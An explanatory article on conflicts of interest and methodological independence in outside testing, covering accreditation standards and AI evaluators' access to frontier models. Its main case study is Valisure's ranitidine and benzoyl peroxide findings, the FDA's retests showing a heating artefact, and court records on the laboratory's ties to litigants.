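# Conflicts of interest and independent method in outside testing laboratories and AI evaluators

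## What outside testing is and what independence means

In outside testing, an organisation that neither makes nor buys a product examines it. Commercial laboratories do this for drugs, cosmetics and food. In the past few years, a much smaller group of organisations has begun testing frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the software around them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, considers outside testers crucial for people to adopt advanced AI with confidence.

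Outside testing is appealing because makers have good reason to judge their own products favorably. But hardly anyone can repeat an outside tester's work. A patient who reads that a heartburn pill contains a carcinogen has no mass spectrometer to check the claim, and a hospital that buys an AI system cannot spend weeks probing it with its safeguards switched off. Both have to take the tester's word, and someone with a stake in the result may be paying for the test. Often this is the maker, but it can also be a lawyer suing the maker or an investor who has bet that its shares will fall.

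### The maker, the buyer and the third party

The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) classifies testers by their relation to the product. First-party activity is done by whoever provides the product, and second-party activity by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. If a maker hires a consultancy and controls its work, that work is still first-party, even if the report carries the consultancy's name.

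"User interest" extends to consumer groups and regulators who enforce product law, so on a strict reading some government testers are not third parties. Ordinary usage is looser. For example, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government institute UK AISI, describes the institute's own work as third-party evaluation. The definition also doesn't count an interest in the product failing. A laboratory working for a plaintiff's lawyer qualifies as a third party because it is independent of the maker and has no use for the product, even though its client has a large stake in the result.

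Testing, audit and certification are different jobs. A test follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of a thing, such as how many nanograms of an impurity a tablet contains. The laboratory can report that amount without judging whether the tablet is acceptable. An audit gathers evidence on how far a product or organisation meets requirements fixed in advance. Certification is a third party's written assurance that the requirements are met.

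People often confuse "certify" and "accredit." NIST, the US national standards institute, cites the Environmental Protection Agency, where some staff talk of certifying laboratories and accrediting workers, while others use the two words the other way around. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety company, prefers "listed" to "certified" because "certified" sounds like a guarantee.

Confusing testing with auditing or certification can do real harm in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for full audits of AI developers, with access to confidential information, but report that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist to audit against. By early 2025, UK AISI had made a similar point about certification, saying the science was too young for an outsider to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Evaluators were still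 describing serious gaps to NPR in the autumn of 2026 (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Most of what outsiders do to AI systems is therefore testing, and anyone who treats a reassuring test report as a safety certificate is reading too much into it.

### Two kinds of independence

A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or career stake that could sway a tester's judgement, whether or not it does. You find one by looking at contracts, shareholdings and careers rather than test results, because a tester with a large stake may still be right.

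Organisational independence means that no interested party has leverage over the tester through ownership, payment, staffing or access. ISO/IEC define independence similarly, as freedom from another's control or authority. Methodological independence is the tester's freedom to choose what to test and how, and to report the result, using a method that others can check. For AI, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor's freedom includes defining the metrics, deciding how to draw out the behaviour in question, and setting the criteria for success or failure.

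Organisational independence and control over the method can each exist without the other. Suppose chemists at a state university, who take no money from a drug maker and lose nothing by offending it, agree to rerun the maker's own purity test exactly as written. They are organisationally independent but have no say over the method, so if the test cannot detect a certain contaminant, they will miss it just as the maker did. AI developers also commission this sort of work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls it "confirmation", in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, or review how the developer designed them. The report distinguishes this from "robustness" work, in which outsiders bring their own methods. Confirmation is useful because reruns do turn up coding errors and odd sensitivities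 to wording, but it can't find problems that the developer's framework wasn't designed to detect.

Suppose a laboratory's main customer owns a large block of its shares. ACCREDIA (2022), Italy's national accreditation body, accepts this arrangement in its guidance, provided that someone has assessed the risk. If the contract lets the chemists choose the samples and the method and publish whatever they find, and they use a published procedure that any rival can repeat, the laboratory has methodological independence but no organisational independence. The owner can end that freedom the first time it dislikes a result, which is a good reason to ask about ownership even when the chemistry is sound.

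### Who pays, and which way the money pushes

A tester's stake in a result can bias it even if nobody fabricates data, because testers decide which samples to take, which method to use, how many times to repeat a measurement and which findings to publish. ACCREDIA considers that sampling alone strongly affects the outcome, and it does not accept a risk analysis that ignores sampling. The direction of the bias depends on which result benefits the tester.

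| Source of support | The tester does better when | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested firm | the firm is content and comes back | leniency |
| Fees from litigants | the result helps the side that pays | alarm for plaintiffs, leniency for defendants |
| Whistleblower awards | a suit over a defect or false claim succeeds | alarm |
| Gains from a falling share price | bad news reaches the market | alarm |
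| Donations | the work suits the donor's view of the problem | depends on the donor |
| Government budgets | ministers and legislators value the work | depends on the politics |
| Access or computing credit from the tested firm | the firm keeps the door open | leniency |

A familiar conflict of interest arises when the tested firm pays the tester. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can turn into rubber-stamping when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They note that the bias can be unconscious.

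Free access and computing credit create much the same pressure as payment, even though no money changes hands, because an evaluator who needs the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that such arrangements "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", as NPR reported. The pressure should ease where rules require developers to provide access. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), developers of the riskiest models are expected to give external evaluators free access under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

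Some payments give testers an incentive to report alarming findings. Under the US False Claims Act, a private party can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, so a tester who brings such a suit earns nothing from finding that a product is fine. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits by buying them back at a lower price. A tester who holds a short position, or sells early access to its findings to a short seller, gains from a frightening report, and gains more if the report is released publicly and all at once.

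Ordinary testing businesses can also profit from alarming results. ACCREDIA lists testing laboratories that also design anti-pollution systems or clean up contaminated sites, so any bad soil sample could bring them more work. ACCREDIA permits the combination if separate staff handle the two businesses, the data are traceable from measurement to report, and the laboratory has included the threat to its impartiality in its risk analysis.

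A fair defence of money that rewards bad news is that it pays for tests no maker would commission. A firm that suspects a defect in its own product has little reason to hire someone who will publish it, but a plaintiff or a short seller has plenty. A tester nobody believes is of no use to a maker or a litigant, so reputation restrains both sides to some degree, though how much is an empirical question.

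Testers funded by donations or public budgets don't depend on paying customers, but their funders may still have an interest in the results. A foundation that gives because it fears a technology may prefer grantees who share that fear, while a donor who owns shares in the tested firm may prefer grantees who don't. Ministers can put pressure on a public laboratory because they want an industry to grow or because they fear being blamed for a missed disaster. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and company payments, but decline to recommend any one payment model because evidence about the alternatives is thin.

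### Method validation and test artefacts

A tester with no stake in the result can still be wrong. Method validation means showing, before anyone relies on the results, that a test measures what it is meant to measure in the material being tested. The US Pharmacopeia, which sets public quality standards for medicines, gives the usual criteria in *Unvalidated methods for medicine quality testing lead to misleading results*. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and precision is agreement between repeated runs. Specificity is the ability to distinguish the target substance from everything else in the sample. The method also needs known limits: the smallest amount it can detect, the smallest amount it can measure reliably (usually larger), and the range over which its readings track the true amount. Robustness means that small changes in the procedure do not significantly affect the result.

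Validation covers only the specific procedure that was validated, even if other versions of the method have the same name. If a laboratory adapts a USP procedure, USP regards the validation as void. Aurora TIC's *ISO 17025 accreditation*, a vendor's guide, states that a laboratory using a published method must show that it can carry the method out correctly on its own premises, while a method devised in-house needs full validation.

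A test artefact is a result that comes from the test procedure rather than the thing tested. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found one when they followed a process that Valisure, then an online pharmacy, had used on heartburn drugs. By USP's account, heating the sample broke it down and formed nitrosamines, the suspected carcinogens that the test was meant to find. A second technique on the same samples gave much lower levels. Repeating the original test would not have exposed the problem, because the heat would have caused the same error each time. Chemists guard against such errors with "orthogonal" methods, which measure the same property by different physical means.

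USP has its own interest here, because it publishes the methods its paper recommends. An unvalidated method may still give the right answer. The case for validation is that outsiders can't tell when it has, that a missed contaminant harms patients, and that a false alarm can lead them to stop taking a medicine they need.

AI tests have the same weakness. A quiz about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology when the tester wants to know about weapon-building. The Frontier Model Forum asks reviewers to check for this mismatch.

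### Accreditation and its limits

Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). Assessors examine the skills of the staff, the suitability of the methods, the equipment, and whether the laboratory can trace its measurements to national standards, according to *Why use an accredited lab* (2019), a leaflet from ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies. The better-known ISO 9001 certificate shows that a laboratory has a quality management system but does not address technical competence (ILAC, 2001).

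Clause 4.1 of the standard, which ACCREDIA reproduces, requires that a laboratory "shall not allow commercial, financial or other pressures to compromise impartiality". The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from ownership, finances, contracts and personnel, and be able to show how it removes or minimises any it finds.

The clause does not require independence. The standard defines impartiality as objectivity, which means that conflicts of interest either do not exist or "are resolved so as not to adversely influence" the laboratory's work. The definition comes with a list of related terms taken from an older standard for certification bodies. NIST's *Impartiality* reports that the drafters deleted "independence" from that list.

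In practice, under ACCREDIA's guidance, a laboratory that depends on a few customers for much of its revenue can hold accreditation if it manages the risk. So can a manufacturer's in-house laboratory, except in some regulated fields such as construction products. The guidance also prohibits some situations outright. Several of these concern records and procedures, such as management making no formal commitment to impartiality or a laboratory not updating its risk analysis after a change of owner.

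An accredited laboratory may belong to the maker of the products it tests. Accreditation applies to the laboratory only for the activities within its scope, and the laboratory can also run tests outside that scope. Accreditation does not certify the products tested or ensure that any single result is correct. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

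### What AI evaluators do

AI evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI system or examine its developer's safety practices. UK AISI describes the main techniques: sets of questions with automatic grading, tasks that a model must complete in many steps with software tools, sessions in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and studies that compare how people perform with and without it. Anyone can try some of these on a product already on sale, but only the developer can supply a model before release, or a version without the safety training and filters that may hide what it can do. The developer's staff also know best how to get strong performance out of the model. Evaluators also need a promise that the company will not keep their questions, because a model trained on them would spoil the next test. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule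 out such training. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some internal results. The developer also controls how much time testers get before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, NPR reported. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days, although the voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

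## Laboratory retests of ranitidine and benzoyl peroxide

Valisure, the online pharmacy whose heartburn-drug test produced the artefact described above, used its own accredited laboratory to test the medicines it sold. In September 2019 it filed a citizen petition, a formal public request, asking the FDA to recall every product containing ranitidine, the drug sold as Zantac. Valisure (2019) reported more than 3,000,000 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen, in a single tablet. The FDA's limit for NDMA in medicines is 96 nanograms a day, so the reported amount was more than 31,000 times the daily limit.

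In March 2024 Valisure announced a similar finding about benzoyl peroxide, a common acne treatment, which it said breaks down into benzene, a known human carcinogen. Other laboratories have now measured both products. Valisure's ranitidine figure was thousands of times too high, but the drug did have a defect and left the US market because of it. The FDA found elevated benzene in a small share of benzoyl peroxide products, though it and Valisure were partly testing different things.

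### How a test at 130°C made NDMA

Valisure used a method the FDA had published for blood-pressure drugs such as valsartan, some of which contained NDMA. The method uses headspace gas chromatography with mass spectrometry (GC/MS). An analyst seals the sample in a vial and heats it, and volatile substances evaporate into the space above the sample. The instrument draws off some of this gas, separates its components in a long, thin column and identifies them by mass. Valisure heated its vials in an oven at 130°C for 15 minutes.

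Heating valsartan drives out the NDMA already in it. But heating ranitidine can create NDMA, because the molecule has both of the parts needed to make it, a dimethylamine group at one end and a group of nitrogen and oxygen atoms that Valisure calls nitrite at the other. In the oven the molecule breaks up, the fragments combine into NDMA, and the NDMA evaporates into the gas that the instrument samples. The mass spectrometer correctly identifies the NDMA, but nearly all of it formed after the analyst closed the vial. According to USP, the FDA's rerun left "charred remains" of the sample.

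Valisure's own results suggest that the NDMA it measured formed in the oven during testing. Its ten samples included several brands and a reference powder of the pure drug, yet the results all fell between 2.44 and 3.27 million ng. Contamination from a factory or a warm warehouse should vary a lot from batch to batch, whereas a reaction in the oven that converts a roughly fixed share of the drug (here about 2% of a 150 mg tablet by weight) would give similar results each time. When the FDA later measured ranitidine without heating it, the most contaminated sample had over 200 times the NDMA concentration of the least contaminated.

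Valisure also suspected the oven, and said so in the petition. It took the high reading as a sign that the molecule was unstable, and developed a version of the test that kept samples at 37°C, body temperature. With that version it found no NDMA in plain tablets. But the petition opens with the 3,000,000 figure and a claim of extremely high levels in every lot tested, and doesn't give the cooler test's result until page 7.

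That null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cooler method could not detect less than 100 ng of NDMA, which is above the daily limit. In its experiments with simulated body fluids, Valisure dissolved a tablet in 100 mL and analysed 1 mL of the solution. If the 100 ng threshold applied to that 1 mL, a tablet would have had to yield about 10,000 ng for the method to detect any. Valisure's other method created NDMA, and the cooler one was probably too insensitive to find the amounts present.

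### What the FDA measured

On 2 October 2019, the FDA announced that the method it used to test blood-pressure drugs was unsuitable for ranitidine "because heating the sample generates NDMA" (FDA, 2020). It recommended liquid chromatography with high-resolution mass spectrometry instead. This technique carries the dissolved sample through the column in a liquid, so the sample does not have to be heated first.

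The FDA's *Laboratory Tests* page lists results by company. Every ranitidine sample contained some NDMA. The highest reading was 860 ng per dose, which is nine times the daily limit but about 3,500 times less than 3,000,000 ng. In over-the-counter 150 mg Zantac tablets, the FDA found between 10 and 360 ng, where Valisure had reported 2.5 million ng. Valisure had also reported 2.95 million ng in a 150 mg tablet from Strides, while the FDA found at most 30 ng in that company's 300 mg tablets. The two laboratories tested different lots, but differences between lots can't plausibly explain gaps this large.

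In a letter to another private laboratory, Emery Pharma, the FDA (2020) reported that it had tested about 180 samples by April 2020 and that 46 of them exceeded the limit. Manufacturers reported similar levels in their own tests.

The FDA is not disinterested, since it had approved ranitidine decades earlier and had published the method that went wrong. In *Benzene in your products, Part 2*, a critical account of Valisure, the chemist Wong (2024) rejects the idea that the agency was simply protecting its reputation, partly because scientists from 11 other regulators and official laboratories have co-written a paper that cites the FDA's criticisms favourably. Emery Pharma's view counts for more because that laboratory also wanted ranitidine recalled, so it had no obvious reason to play the problem down. In *N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) in Ranitidine*, the laboratory reports that its chemists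 looked at the structure of the molecule, suspected the 130°C step and turned to cooler methods.

Valisure's hot test had some value as a screen because it picked out the two drugs that deserved a closer look, though it could not show how much NDMA a patient swallows. Valisure compared ten heartburn drugs and found nearly 3 million ng of NDMA from ranitidine, 41,693 ng from nizatidine, which carries the same two chemical groups, and none from the other eight. The FDA later found small amounts of NDMA in nizatidine, which some makers recalled, and none in five of the other eight drugs.

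### Nitrite and the simulated stomach

Valisure also argued that ranitidine could turn into NDMA inside the body. It put a 150 mg tablet into 100 mL of artificial stomach fluid for an hour, with and without added sodium nitrite. People eat nitrite in processed meat, and drugs that suppress stomach acid let more nitrite-producing bacteria grow. Valisure detected no NDMA without nitrite, but found 23,600 and 304,500 ng with the two highest nitrite doses.

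FDA scientists ran a similar experiment for two hours using their lower-temperature method. In *In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine*, Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues (2021) used two volumes of fluid, 50 mL to represent a fasting stomach and 250 mL to represent a stomach after a glass of water. The table gives the NDMA per 150 mg tablet in strongly acidic fluid (pH 1.2), with a dash for any combination the laboratory did not report.

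| Added nitrite (µmol/L) | Valisure, 100 mL | FDA, 50 mL | FDA, 250 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not detected | 22 ng | not detected |
| 100 | – | 21 ng | not detected |
| 1,000 | – | 24 ng | not detected |
| 5,000 | – | 24 ng | 7,353 ng |
| 10,000 | not detected | 15,067 ng | 23,453 ng |
| 25,000 | 23,600 ng | – | – |
| 50,000 | 304,500 ng | – | – |

The readings of 21 to 24 ng reflect NDMA that was already in the tablets. The two laboratories do agree that ranitidine forms NDMA when there is enough nitrite and strong acid. At 10,000 µmol/L the FDA found NDMA where Valisure had found none, which fits the suspicion that Valisure's lower-temperature method was insensitive.

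The dispute is over how much nitrite a stomach contains. Gao and colleagues reviewed 26 clinical studies and put the upper end of the normal range at about 100 µmol/L. Valisure found NDMA only at 250 and 500 times that level. The rate of the reaction's final step is proportional to the square of the concentration of protonated nitrite (nitrite that has picked up a hydrogen ion from the acid). With acidity and everything else held constant, 250 times as much nitrite therefore makes that step run 62,500 times as fast.

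Acidity makes Valisure's conditions even less realistic. Its test combined strong acid with far more nitrite than the studies found in any stomach, yet strongly acidic stomachs contain very little nitrite. In a series of 457 patients that Gao and colleagues cite, 95% of those with a stomach pH below 4 had less than 1 µmol/L. Higher levels occurred when the acid was weak, but weak acid slows the reaction because it protonates less of the nitrite. At a constant 10,000 µmol/L of nitrite, the FDA's yield fell from 11,822 ng at pH 1.2 to 222 ng at pH 5.

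The FDA paper also has weak points. Its summary states that no NDMA formed at up to 50 times the normal nitrite range, but this is true only of the 50 mL experiments. NDMA did form at that level in 250 mL. Gao and colleagues consider that case unrealistic because drinking water dilutes both the acid and the nitrite.

They also criticise a later study that Valisure co-authored, which found 947 ng of NDMA at 1,000 µmol/L of nitrite. They suggest that this NDMA may have been in the tablet from the start, because the yield was the same at 2,500 µmol/L and the study did not report a baseline. That is possible, but the tablet would have needed about twice the highest NDMA concentration the FDA found in its 180 or so samples. An old or badly stored tablet might reach that level, but nobody can tell without a baseline. Even the lower nitrite level, 1,000 µmol/L, is ten times the top of the normal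 range.

Valisure replied to the FDA's first stomach results in November 2019. According to the trade publication HBW Insight, the company noted that it had also found no NDMA in plain simulated stomach and intestinal fluid, and it stressed the risk from nitrite in food. The FDA did not dismiss the nitrite concern at the time, and in December 2019 it advised people who stayed on ranitidine to consider eating less processed meat while it investigated further.

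### The trial in people

Valisure's petition called human studies arguably the most important evidence and relied on one from Stanford University. The Stanford researchers reported in 2016 that the NDMA in volunteers' urine rose from 110 to 47,600 ng over the 24 hours after they took ranitidine. Gao and colleagues report that the researchers have since retracted or corrected their NDMA findings in two journals because GC/MS produces artefacts when ranitidine is present in the sample. Valisure's laboratory result and its main human evidence therefore shared a weakness, so the human study could not independently confirm the laboratory result.

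FDA scientists ran a better-controlled trial in 2020 and published it in *JAMA* in 2021. They used a crossover design, which compares each person's results on the drug with the same person's results on a placebo. They gave 18 healthy volunteers 300 mg of ranitidine and a placebo at different times, in random order, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was which. The volunteers took both on a diet without cured meat and then again on a diet with it, to test the nitrite theory. Seventeen completed the trial.

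On the diet without cured meat, the median amount of NDMA in 24 hours of urine was 0.6 ng with ranitidine and 10.5 ng with placebo. With cured meat, the medians were 11.9 and 23.4 ng. Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.54 and P = 0.71). *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, a 2023 review of the FDA division's work, reports that the scientists also found no increase in NDMA in the volunteers' blood.

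This is strong evidence against a rise as large as the Stanford team reported, but weaker evidence against a small one. Valisure's petition cites earlier research suggesting that only about 0.05% of NDMA leaves the body in urine. If so, an extra 96 ng in the body would add about 0.05 ng to the urine, far too little to distinguish from the effects of diet. The trial was also small and included only healthy people. Still, two academics outside the FDA wrote in an accompanying editorial that the trial and the stomach study together should relieve much of the earlier concern (Oakes, 2021, *FDA studies*).

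### Why ranitidine still left the market

On 1 April 2020, before the trial began, the FDA asked every manufacturer to withdraw ranitidine, because it generally has no power to order a drug recall. Muenz reports in *Ranitidine (Zantac) Recall Brings into Question Accuracy of Safety Testing Methods* that companies in Canada had already stopped distribution in September 2019.

The FDA's reason was that ranitidine keeps forming NDMA on the shelf. Its scientists stored products in extra heat and humidity to imitate ageing, including one test at 40°C and 75% humidity. After two weeks, NDMA had risen in every product. At room temperature, NDMA rose within a single batch over five months, although some products changed much less than others. The FDA told Emery Pharma that it was no longer confident that any ranitidine product would stay stable until its expiry date.

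Many samples were still within the limit when the FDA tested them, but neither the agency nor a shopper could tell whether a particular packet had spent the summer in a hot delivery van. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said in the agency's announcement that ranitidine should not be available unless its quality could be assured. The health risk at the levels found was modest. The FDA compared those levels to the NDMA in grilled or smoked meat, and it does not expect someone who takes in up to 96 ng every day for 70 years to have a higher risk of cancer.

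Valisure deserves part of the credit for the withdrawal. The FDA acknowledged that information from third-party laboratories had prompted its new testing, and Wong, otherwise a harsh critic of Valisure, gives it some credit for raising the problem. Valisure's chief executive, David Light, called ranitidine "fundamentally unstable" in the company's *Scientific Studies Show Ranitidine Associated With Carcinogen Formation*, and the storage tests support him. They don't support the 3,000,000 figure, and the evidence has gone against the company's continuing claim that NDMA forms during digestion. Woodcock told reporters that the build-up might be "a fixable problem", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, and FDA scientists wrote in 2023 that ranitidine could return if a manufacturer made a stable version with little NDMA.

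### Benzoyl peroxide and benzene

Valisure's record was mixed before it turned to acne products. In 2020 it reported much higher levels of NDMA in the diabetes drug metformin than the FDA did. Wong reports that FDA scientists traced the difference to instrument settings that counted a second chemical along with the NDMA, which made Valisure's results five times too high on average. But when Valisure found benzene in 27% of 294 batches of sunscreen in 2021, recalls of major brands followed, according to its *A Track Record of Action*.

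In those earlier products the benzene came from raw materials or propellants, but Valisure claimed that benzoyl peroxide, the active ingredient, itself degrades into benzene "under normal conditions", so the whole market may be affected. Its 2024 petition described tests at 37°C, 50°C and 70°C and reported high levels of benzene in many batches. The lowest temperature is body temperature, and the highest (158°F) is well above what a bathroom cabinet is likely to reach.

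The FDA published its response in March 2025, and Bexis (2025) quotes it at length on a legal blog that sides with drug-industry defendants. The agency tested 95 benzoyl peroxide products and found undetectable or extremely low levels of benzene in more than 90% of them. Bexis also counts 84 products with no problem, but that is 88% and doesn't match the FDA's figure. Companies recalled specified lots of six products from shops and online sellers, but the FDA did not tell people to stop using tubes they already had. It considered the cancer risk very low even after decades of daily use.

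| | Valisure, 2024 | FDA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | does benzoyl peroxide form benzene, including in heat? | are products contaminated with benzene? |
| Temperatures reported | 37°C, 50°C and 70°C | none |
| Result | high levels in many batches | over 90% of 95 products undetectable or extremely low |
| Action | asked the FDA to act | recalls of lots of six products |

The FDA's results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary acne products are widely and badly contaminated. They don't show how much benzene forms in a tube left in a hot car for a week, because the FDA surveyed contamination and didn't test storage in heat. A direct retest would use a method both sides accept, measure each product before heating, and keep the same lots at the same temperatures for the same time. Many ranitidine tablets passed when fresh, which is a reason to take storage seriously. But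 a result at 70°C doesn't establish what happens at room temperature, and Valisure needs room-temperature evidence to support its phrase "normal conditions".

The FDA also used its announcement to warn that unvalidated methods can report far more benzene than a product contains. USP had made the same complaint about Valisure in 2023. When the FDA criticised the company's methods in a 2022 letter, Valisure answered that its testing was for "informational and marketing use and not for regulatory purposes", according to USP. That defence is weak, because Valisure had used its results in petitions asking a regulator to recall drugs. On benzoyl peroxide, Valisure points to its papers in *Environmental Health Perspectives* and the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. Peer-reviewed papers give outsiders more to check than a press release does, though reviewers rarely repeat the measurements.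 Outsiders could not yet fully check the FDA's results either, because the agency had not published them in full when it announced the recalls.

### Accuracy and motive

A retest can show whether a number is right and sometimes why it is wrong, but not why the first laboratory published it. Valisure took its ranitidine method from the FDA, and the oven would have produced the same 3,000,000 ng whether the test was done for a charity, a drug maker or a plaintiff's lawyer.

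The evidence about Valisure's motives is mixed. Its ranitidine petition asked the FDA to require independent testing of medicines, a service Valisure could sell. But its pharmacy also stopped selling ranitidine and did not expect a refund on its stock. With benzoyl peroxide, Wong found that three senior people at Valisure had applied for a patent on ways to stabilise the ingredient in March 2023, about a year before the company warned the public. She sees a clear conflict of interest, because alarm about benzene could create demand for the technology, but she allows that people who discover a dangerous defect may simply want to fix it. (Wong discloses that she earns commission on some product links.) Even perfect measurements of benzene in every tube on the market would not show which explanation is right, because that would take contracts, correspondence and testimony.

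## Court and regulatory records on commercial testing laboratories

Lawsuits and inspections have made some of that material public. The makers of Zantac subpoenaed Valisure's emails, FDA inspectors copied its laboratory records, and Unilever filed one of Valisure's sales letters in court. Most descriptions of these records come from lawyers, companies or officials with something at stake, so the source of each description matters.

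### Valisure's business

David Light and Adam Clark-Joseph, friends from Yale, founded Valisure in 2015. According to Valisure's *About us*, the idea came after Clark-Joseph suffered severe complications from an anticonvulsant drug that varied from batch to batch. The company gained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in 2017 and opened its online pharmacy a year later. Bloomberg's *Tiny Lab Finds Danger in Dry Shampoos, Zantac While FDA Trails* (2022), a sympathetic profile, reports that Valisure rejected about 10% of the drugs it bought. Valisure couldn't sell batches that failed, but rejections also gave customers a reason to use a pharmacy that ran its own tests.

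Valisure sold the pharmacy in April 2021 and now sells testing to health systems, drug buyers and manufacturers. Its lawyer, William Egan, told a judge in January 2022 that the company's 2020 revenue was about $700,000 (transcript in *In re Zantac*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2022). Valisure depended on investors. According to GSK, which developed Zantac and was fighting thousands of lawsuits over it, they put in $4.3 million in October 2019, a month after the ranitidine petition, and another $3.7 million the following July. Light told Bloomberg that the individual investors were mainly doctors and lawyers.

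Valisure also wanted a law that would create customers for it. It paid the lobbying firm of Tom Daschle, a former senator, $190,000 in 2019 and 2020, according to Legal Newsline's *The FDA calls it 'unreliable,' but drug-testing lab that kickstarts class actions*. In its petitions, Valisure routinely asks the FDA to require independent testing, and in 2020 the agency replied that such testing was "generally not warranted".

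Legal Newsline belongs to the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns to limit lawsuits against companies and is part of the main American business lobby. Its coverage of Valisure is hostile and sometimes wrong. It has written several times that Valisure heated an artificial stomach to 266°F, which confuses two separate experiments, an oven test at 130°C (266°F) and a test in simulated stomach fluid. But it also reports useful court filings that other outlets have ignored.

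### From a test to a petition to a lawsuit

Valisure typically finds a carcinogen in products on sale, petitions the FDA for a recall and announces the petition to the press. Law firms then file class actions that cite its results. When Valisure announced its petition on acne products, Bloomberg and CNN ran stories, and the first lawsuits followed a couple of days later, according to Legal Newsline's *Valisure-driven class action could get lawyers $1.2 million* (2025).

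Many of these suits don't claim that anyone fell ill. The buyers who sued Unilever over dry shampoo argued that they would have paid less, or bought something else, if the company had disclosed a risk of benzene. They did not have to prove that the shampoo gave anyone cancer, so their case depended largely on the laboratory result.

| Product | Valisure's petition | First lawsuits | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
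| Ranitidine | 13 September 2019 | the same day | from later that month |
| Procter & Gamble sprays | 4 November 2021 | the same day | later that month |
| Unilever dry shampoo | announced 1 November 2022 | 21 September 2022 | 18 October 2022 |
| Acne products | March 2024 | a few days later | March 2025, some lots |

A law firm that sues on the day of a petition almost certainly knew about it beforehand, because a complaint takes time to draft and the FDA doesn't post petitions instantly. For both ranitidine and the Procter & Gamble sprays, one of those firms belonged to Light's brother-in-law, Yitzhak Levin. The Procter & Gamble cases settled for $2.4 million for the lawyers and $25,000 in cash and $3.5 million in vouchers for class members, Legal Newsline reports. People close to the laboratory could therefore profit from an alarming result and had advance notice of it, though none of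 this proves that anyone altered a measurement.

In the dry shampoo case, events happened in a different order. The *Little v Unilever amended consolidated class action complaint* (2023) alleges that the plaintiffs gave Unilever the test results, that Unilever denied finding benzene and kept selling, and that several plaintiffs then sued. Unilever (2022) recalled the products four weeks later because of the "potential presence of benzene". Valisure (2022) announced its petition to the regulator two weeks after that. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore had results about six weeks before Valisure's announcement.

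### The offer to Unilever

In September 2022, the month of that lawsuit, Marty Sipple, a lawyer for Valisure, wrote to Unilever. He offered to test its aerosol products for benzene for $1.25 million up front and $250,000 a month, and promised to keep the results confidential. Unilever later filed the letter in a separate class action over antiperspirants. The company complained that plaintiffs had already paid Valisure for the research behind that case, and suggested that Valisure might have been offering to leave Unilever's products out of its petition.

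The first year would have cost Unilever $4.25 million, about six times Valisure's 2020 revenue and more than the $3.625 million Unilever later agreed to pay to settle the dry shampoo case.

Valisure was asking Unilever for money while holding damaging results about the company. If it was also working for people suing Unilever, as Unilever says, it had a conflict of interest that confidentiality would have made worse. The request may still have been innocent, since Valisure sells tests, a company with a contamination problem needs them, and confidentiality is normal in commercial testing (ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to protect clients' information). Unilever's suggestion about the petition is a defendant's inference, and Valisure did later name Unilever brands in public. A tester could avoid such a conflict by refusing paid work from any company whose products it is about to report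 on.

Valisure declined to name its clients to Legal Newsline. It said law firms "occasionally" hire it as a consulting expert, but it had no contracts with any plaintiffs' firm "regarding the Zantac MDL", the multidistrict litigation that brought the federal Zantac cases before one Florida judge.

### What the drug makers learned from subpoenas

GSK sought Valisure's internal documents as evidence that the laboratory had planned its ranitidine findings with plaintiffs' lawyers. By January 2022, GSK had about 3,100 pages from Valisure and many more from other scientists. GSK's lawyer, Patrick Oot, told Magistrate Judge Bruce Reinhart that about 12% of Valisure's revenue came from lawyers. That would be roughly $84,000 if the share applied to 2020. Oot also alleged that a class-action lawyer had helped write the petition, and that Emery Pharma had told Valisure its method was flawed months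 before Valisure filed. Valisure did disclose the suspicion about the oven in the petition, so it had not hidden the flaw entirely.

Egan answered that GSK had "shaded" its summaries of the emails. He acknowledged that Valisure had relationships and some contracts with plaintiffs' firms but denied that it was "in cahoots" with them. He said the company stood by its testing. Another lawyer pointed out that defendants in the hand sanitizer cases had also sent products to Valisure for testing.

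Earlier in the hearing, the judge had asked the plaintiffs whether they would use Valisure's work to prove that Zantac causes cancer. Their lawyer, Michael McGlamry, said no. Reinhart compared Valisure to a police informant whose tip leads to an undercover purchase. In such a case, the jury hears about the purchase and doesn't need to assess the informant. GSK objected that this was artificial, because Valisure had done the laboratory work for a 2021 study that the plaintiffs had cited earlier in the litigation.

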